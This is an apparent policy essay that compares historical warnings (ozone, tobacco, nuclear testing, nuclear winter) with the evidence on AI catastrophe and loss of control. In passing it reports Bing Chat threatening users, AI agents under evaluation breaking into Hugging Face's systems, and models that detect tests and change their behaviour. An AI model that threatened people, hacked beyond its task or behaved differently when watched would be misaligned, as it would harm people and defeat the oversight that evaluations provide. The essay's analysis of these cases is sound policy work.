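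How much the scientists contributed to the 1963 test ban treaty is uncertain, but they had at least given President Kennedy a way to explain it. When he presented the treaty on television, he spoke of children with bone cancer and leukaemia.

### Does it take a shock?

A post on historical warning shots in The Option Space, a Substack newsletter, compares several accidents and crises and finds that such events are most likely to produce a treaty when a competent international body already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests roughly align, and a solution is ready. The idea builds on the political scientist John Kingdon's argument that policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable proposal, and a favourable political mood coincide.

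Nuclear accidents have led to different policy responses. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led about 140,000 people to leave their homes and changed American safety rules, but it produced no treaty. The Chernobyl explosion in 1986 spread fallout across Europe, and within five months governments had agreed on two conventions, which the International Atomic Energy Agency had the staff to draft. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan.

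This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference. By 2011 the Chernobyl conventions on notification and assistance already existed, so governments had less left to agree on. Those conventions also demanded little of governments, since they require them to warn their neighbours and arrange for help but not to close any reactors.

A shock is clearly not enough by itself, and it isn't always necessary. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and required warning labels on cigarettes after a committee had read 7,000 papers. The hole's effect on the 1987 negotiations is harder to judge. Sunstein thinks its vividness changed them, while Benedick left it out of the official case. Nobody can separate its effect from those of the first international assessment and progress on substitutes, because all three came at almost the same time.

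The shock that leads to a policy may also involve a different danger from the one scientists warned about. The test ban came nine years after the disastrous test at Bikini but only ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, which had made both governments afraid of war, not strontium. The warning about nuclear winter could never have had a useful shock of its own, because only the nuclear war it was meant to prevent would prove it right.

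### Adopting a policy and keeping it

The table suggests that governments acted when the remedy seemed to place little burden on the people who had to agree to it, and that the state of the evidence mattered less. China's one-child policy is only a partial exception. It placed an enormous burden on parents, but they had no say in whether it was adopted.

Whether a policy lasts depends on who would lose if it ended. By the early 1990s, chemical companies had invested in replacements for CFCs, and a government that left the ozone treaty would have faced its trade restrictions. The weapons laboratories had moved nuclear testing underground and had little need to resume tests in the atmosphere. Even cigarette companies benefited from warning labels, which they cited in court against smokers who said they had not been told of the risks. American limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles had fewer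 such defenders, and a new administration could repeal them without Congress.

A policy may also last because it is weak. Cigarette warning labels and the test ban both survived for decades partly because they left cigarette sales and warhead production largely intact. Barrett's three conditions imply the same trade-off between strength and durability, since a treaty that requires nothing can keep all its members indefinitely. The one-child policy did great harm for 35 years, and its survival shows that the state could enforce it but not that the forecasts behind it were right.

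### How much six cases can show

In a table with six rows and eight columns, almost any explanation will find some support. The problem is worst for ozone. By 1987 nearly everything in its row favoured action, so the case fits the explanations of Haas, Sunstein, Barrett and Parson and can't show which of them is right. Sunstein warns that he has only two data points. The table's entries are also judgements, and anyone who fills them in today knows how each case turned out.

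We chose famous cases for this report, and they became famous because they went unusually well or caused unusually bitter fights. This leaves out dangers that officials dealt with quietly and warnings that nobody remembers. In a fair sample, cost might look less important, or we might find many cheap remedies that governments ignored.

The cases are also not independent. Crutzen worked on both ozone and nuclear winter, and Frederick Seitz worked with tobacco industry money before he entered disputes about the climate. Kyoto's designers deliberately borrowed from earlier treaties. Steve Rayner and Gwyn Prins, whom Asterisk quotes, argued in 2007 that this was a mistake because methods that had worked for ozone, sulphur and nuclear weapons did not suit carbon. If they are right, Montreal's success partly caused Kyoto's failure, so treating the two as separate tests of a theory counts some of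 the same evidence twice.

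## What do these cases show about evidence of AI risk?

Writers who want AI regulated soon already cite the precedents of tobacco and climate change, where companies kept asking for more evidence while the harm grew. Those who would rather wait could cite Ehrlich's famine predictions or China's one-child policy. None of these cases closely resembles AI. They are a better guide to gathering and checking evidence of a danger than to whether AI is dangerous.

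The catastrophes in dispute include AI-assisted attacks, for example with biological weapons, and loss of control. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses "loss of control" for cases in which people cannot reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own.

### The case against waiting

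In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models because he wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence such models could cause mass casualties. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compare such demands for evidence with earlier campaigns for delay. They print three unattributed quotations that are hard to tell apart and ask readers to guess the source of each. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from the letter to Newsom, and one from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change.

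The resemblance doesn't show that the letter was wrong. Someone who told Song Jian that his evidence was too uncertain for drastic action would have used much the same words, and would have been right. The precedents Casper and colleagues list (tobacco, acid rain, ozone and climate) all involve dangers that proved real, so they can't show how often a demand for more evidence is justified.

A better argument is that companies control much of the evidence of AI risk. In 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that threatened some of its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents may come out in court. A government that relies on companies to volunteer such evidence may not get it for a long time.

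Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Process rules might require developers to register large models, report incidents and let outsiders assess the risks. They accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce evidence. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted 9 of 15 such measures by February 2025, and the United States had adopted one, a government AI safety institute.

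Rudner's reasoning about the costs of error supports the distinction. The earlier formula assumed that action always works. If it prevents a real catastrophe only with probability *e*, acting is the better bet when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *eM*).

Suppose that a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and that *p* is the probability that the danger is real. A ban that is certain to work but costs 100 units if the danger is absent is worth adopting when *p* is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. A reporting rule that costs 1 unit if the danger is absent and has only a one-in-ten chance of leading to prevention is worth adopting when *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a cheap rule can be worth adopting even if it will probably achieve nothing. The argument depends on the rule being cheap. Casper and colleagues point out that large developers have already promised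 to take many of these steps, but those promises don't show that the rule would be cheap for smaller companies.

### The case against haste

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from highly advanced AI is meaningless, because nobody has past data to calibrate the estimate. If they are right, nobody can say whether *p* is above 9% or below 1%, which is as serious a problem for anyone who claims that the danger is negligible as for anyone proposing a ban.

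Demanding action on weak evidence can also provoke a backlash. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) says that some of the least sensible people warning about AI in 2023 and 2024 demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and that a backlash was inevitable. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, so he has a reason to distance himself from them. His own experience suggests that a more measured tone offers little protection. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published that September, acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings had brought accusations of hype and "doomerism". A month later, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary".

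China's one-child policy did great harm on the basis of weak evidence, which makes it a stronger argument against haste than any backlash. A duty to report AI incidents could hardly do as much damage, so the precedent applies mainly to strict and irreversible measures.

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 19 colleagues took a middle position in 2025. They want policy to rest on credible and actionable evidence, but they acknowledge that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used uncertainty to prevent action. They consider evidence of marginal risk the most useful, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also want governments to help produce evidence by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, monitoring harm after release, and protecting outside researchers from legal action, since some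 have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards.

Casper and colleagues had criticised an earlier article by Bommasani and others because five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. The 2025 article lists such ties. The two groups now recommend many of the same measures and differ mostly on how much evidence a government needs before it imposes costly limits. Marginal risk is a good test for misuse, because officials can compare an attacker who has AI with one who doesn't. It is less helpful for loss of control, because existing tools such as search engines can't escape human control and so don't provide a useful baseline.

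### Nuclear winter

*Today's AI Threat*, a summary from CISAC, a Stanford security centre, compares AI with nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. The comparison is meant to emphasise complicated disruption that spreads through global systems, such as disinformation that weakens democracy, over a single sudden disaster.

The more useful similarity is that both warnings rely on a chain of steps, because nobody has observed a nuclear winter or an AI catastrophe. An error in one step can invalidate the conclusion. The remedies also face a similar objection. Officials feared that deep cuts in warheads would weaken deterrence, and opponents of an AI pause fear that authoritarian states would take the lead in AI.

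Researchers can already test AI systems, whereas those who study nuclear winter can't burn a city to measure its smoke. Some evidence of AI risk also comes from outside the laboratory. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reply that the agents did what their developers had built them to do, and that the failure was in security and oversight.

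These explanations are compatible. The panel wrote that the immediate lesson was about neglected cybersecurity, and it did not predict a severe loss of control. The incident is good evidence for some of the early steps in the chain, as the Antarctic flights were for ozone chemistry, but much weaker evidence that a more capable system would do something catastrophic.

Tests of AI also have a weakness that atmospheric measurements don't, because some systems can tell whether they are being tested and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A reassuring result may therefore mean only that the system recognised the test.

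### Ozone

The ozone treaty is the most encouraging precedent, and AI shares one of its advantages. Only a few companies build the most powerful models, just as a few companies made most CFCs. Some of these companies also want rules that bind their competitors, as American CFC producers did in 1986.

AI risk mostly lacks the other advantages of the ozone case. Scientists can measure the concentration of chlorine in the stratosphere and connect it to ozone loss, but AI risk has no equivalent number. Regulators often use the amount of computing that went into a model, which Casper and colleagues accept is a poor proxy for danger, though perhaps the only practical one until governments can evaluate models well. Customers could also replace CFCs with something that did the same job. A company that wants a highly capable AI system has no equally capable substitute known to be safe, because the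 capability it is paying for is also a source of the risk.

Even the advantage of having few producers may be temporary, because people can download and modify smaller models, which may have few safeguards. A treaty among today's largest developers would not cover everyone who could cause harm.

### Tobacco

Tobacco is the best precedent for companies that hold evidence the public lacks. In some ways the problem is worse with AI. Doll and Hill could study smokers in London hospitals without any help from cigarette makers, but outsiders can't study an unreleased model without its developer's permission. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Outsiders have few ways to check whether those employees are right.

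The timing of disclosure has already caused a dispute. At a meeting with President Trump in late September 2026, Amodei didn't mention safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published an account the following evening. Curi quotes an official who accused the company of "hiding the ball". Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it had finished its reviews. The delay shows why a company alone shouldn't decide when to report, though it is nothing like the decades for which tobacco companies misled the public.

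The tobacco analogy is limited because cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, while the heads of the leading AI companies warn that theirs might be. Policy makers can learn from the tobacco case to distrust an industry's reassurances, but not how to treat its warnings.

### An IPCC for AI?

Two bodies now assess research on AI for governments. One produced *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), part of a series that countries commissioned at a summit at Bletchley in Britain. The other, a UN panel, is newer and has a wider remit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares it with the IPCC.

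| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 1988 | Bletchley summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 |
| Subject | Climate change | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military ones |
| Experts | Hundreds of unpaid authors per cycle | More than 100 contributors | 40 members |
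| Governments' role | Approve outlines, and summaries line by line | 29 countries nominate advisers; experts control the content | Appoint members; do not approve findings |
| Timing | Every six to seven years | 2025 and February 2026 | Annual reports, plus short briefs |
| Policy advice | Avoids prescribing policy | No specific recommendations | Avoids prescribing policy |

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026 and a brief on the Hugging Face incident in September. Its next annual report is due in time for a meeting in New York in May 2027. The *Preliminary Report*'s central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The report also said that governments that wait for clear evidence may get it only after their chance to act has passed.

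An IPCC cycle would be far too slow. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports the panel's estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. After *t* months with a doubling time of *d*, complexity has grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

That is a factor of between 3.3 and 8 in one year, so even an annual report describes systems well behind the newest ones. Over six years the factor would be at least 1,200 if the trend continued unchanged, which nobody should expect.

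The panel gives up some of the IPCC's safeguards to work faster. Its briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and it released its September brief before editing was complete. Governments cannot weaken its findings, but they also have less reason to feel bound by them. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have more influence over the panel and richer countries refused, according to a Council on Foreign Relations writer who had negotiated for the developing countries. He also notes that four of the panel's members work mainly for large American technology companies, which could damage its credibility on a subject that those companies dominate.

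Critics have already accused the panel of being too lenient on companies. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that its definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. Choosing a definition is the kind of early judgement that Douglas found in the dioxin studies, because it can steer readers towards a technical or a legal remedy before they reach any findings. Tucker and colleagues would prefer the panel to emphasise companies' legal liability. That is also a policy preference, and a reasonable one, but liability works poorly when a harm is too large for any company to pay for.

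### When the producer gives the warning

On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law for developers of the most advanced models. It calls for risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside companies, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one, and broader control over the pace of progress. OpenAI's leaders also called for shared limits that day.

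David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would get rules start-ups couldn't afford to follow. He argued that a big developer can spread the fixed cost of compliance over one family of models, while companies with many small custom models cannot. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks had also suggested in September that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated".

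His point about fixed costs is good, and lawmakers could address it by exempting small models. How much it counts against Amodei's plan depends on which models the law covers, since Amodei wants to regulate only the most advanced systems. The charge about motive is much less useful, because a company can profit from a rule that is also needed, as DuPont may have done when it replaced CFCs.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes the fairer complaint that when Amodei wrote his first essay, Anthropic was leading the race he wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. A developer also gains if investors believe its product is powerful enough to be dangerous, so Amodei's warnings alone are weak evidence of the danger. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model makes them somewhat more believable, though the delay is short. Data that outsiders can check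 would be much stronger evidence.

AI also differs from the earlier cases in its large benefits. Consumers lost little by giving up CFC sprays, but Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, *F* is very large for a permanent ban, so justifying one requires a higher probability of disaster. *F* is far smaller for a 90-day wait, which would only delay the cures. Amodei's estimate of the benefits needs as much scrutiny as his estimate of the risks. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

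Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. The ozone treaty came 13 years after the first paper on CFCs, so eleven weeks is too soon to call the warnings a failure.

### Which lessons transfer

The best-supported lesson is that outsiders need access to what companies know. Tobacco companies' internal documents exposed decades of deception, and air samples revealed unreported CFC production. Casper and colleagues, Bommasani and colleagues, and Amodei all support some form of outside scrutiny, although they disagree about much else.

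A second lesson is to agree in advance which findings should trigger which response. Bommasani and colleagues suggest this because people who disagree about when a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. The idea is promising, but DuPont's 1975 promise to stop making CFCs shows how it can fail, because the company itself decided whether the evidence was good enough. An AI company's promise to pause at some level of danger has the same weakness unless somebody else judges whether its models have reached that level.

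The historical cases provide almost no evidence about the probability of an AI catastrophe. The danger of AI doesn't depend on Ehrlich's mistakes or on Molina and Rowland's success. The cases also don't support a confident forecast of the politics. The closest precedent for an industry asking for limits on itself is the American CFC producers, who expected to have substitutes.
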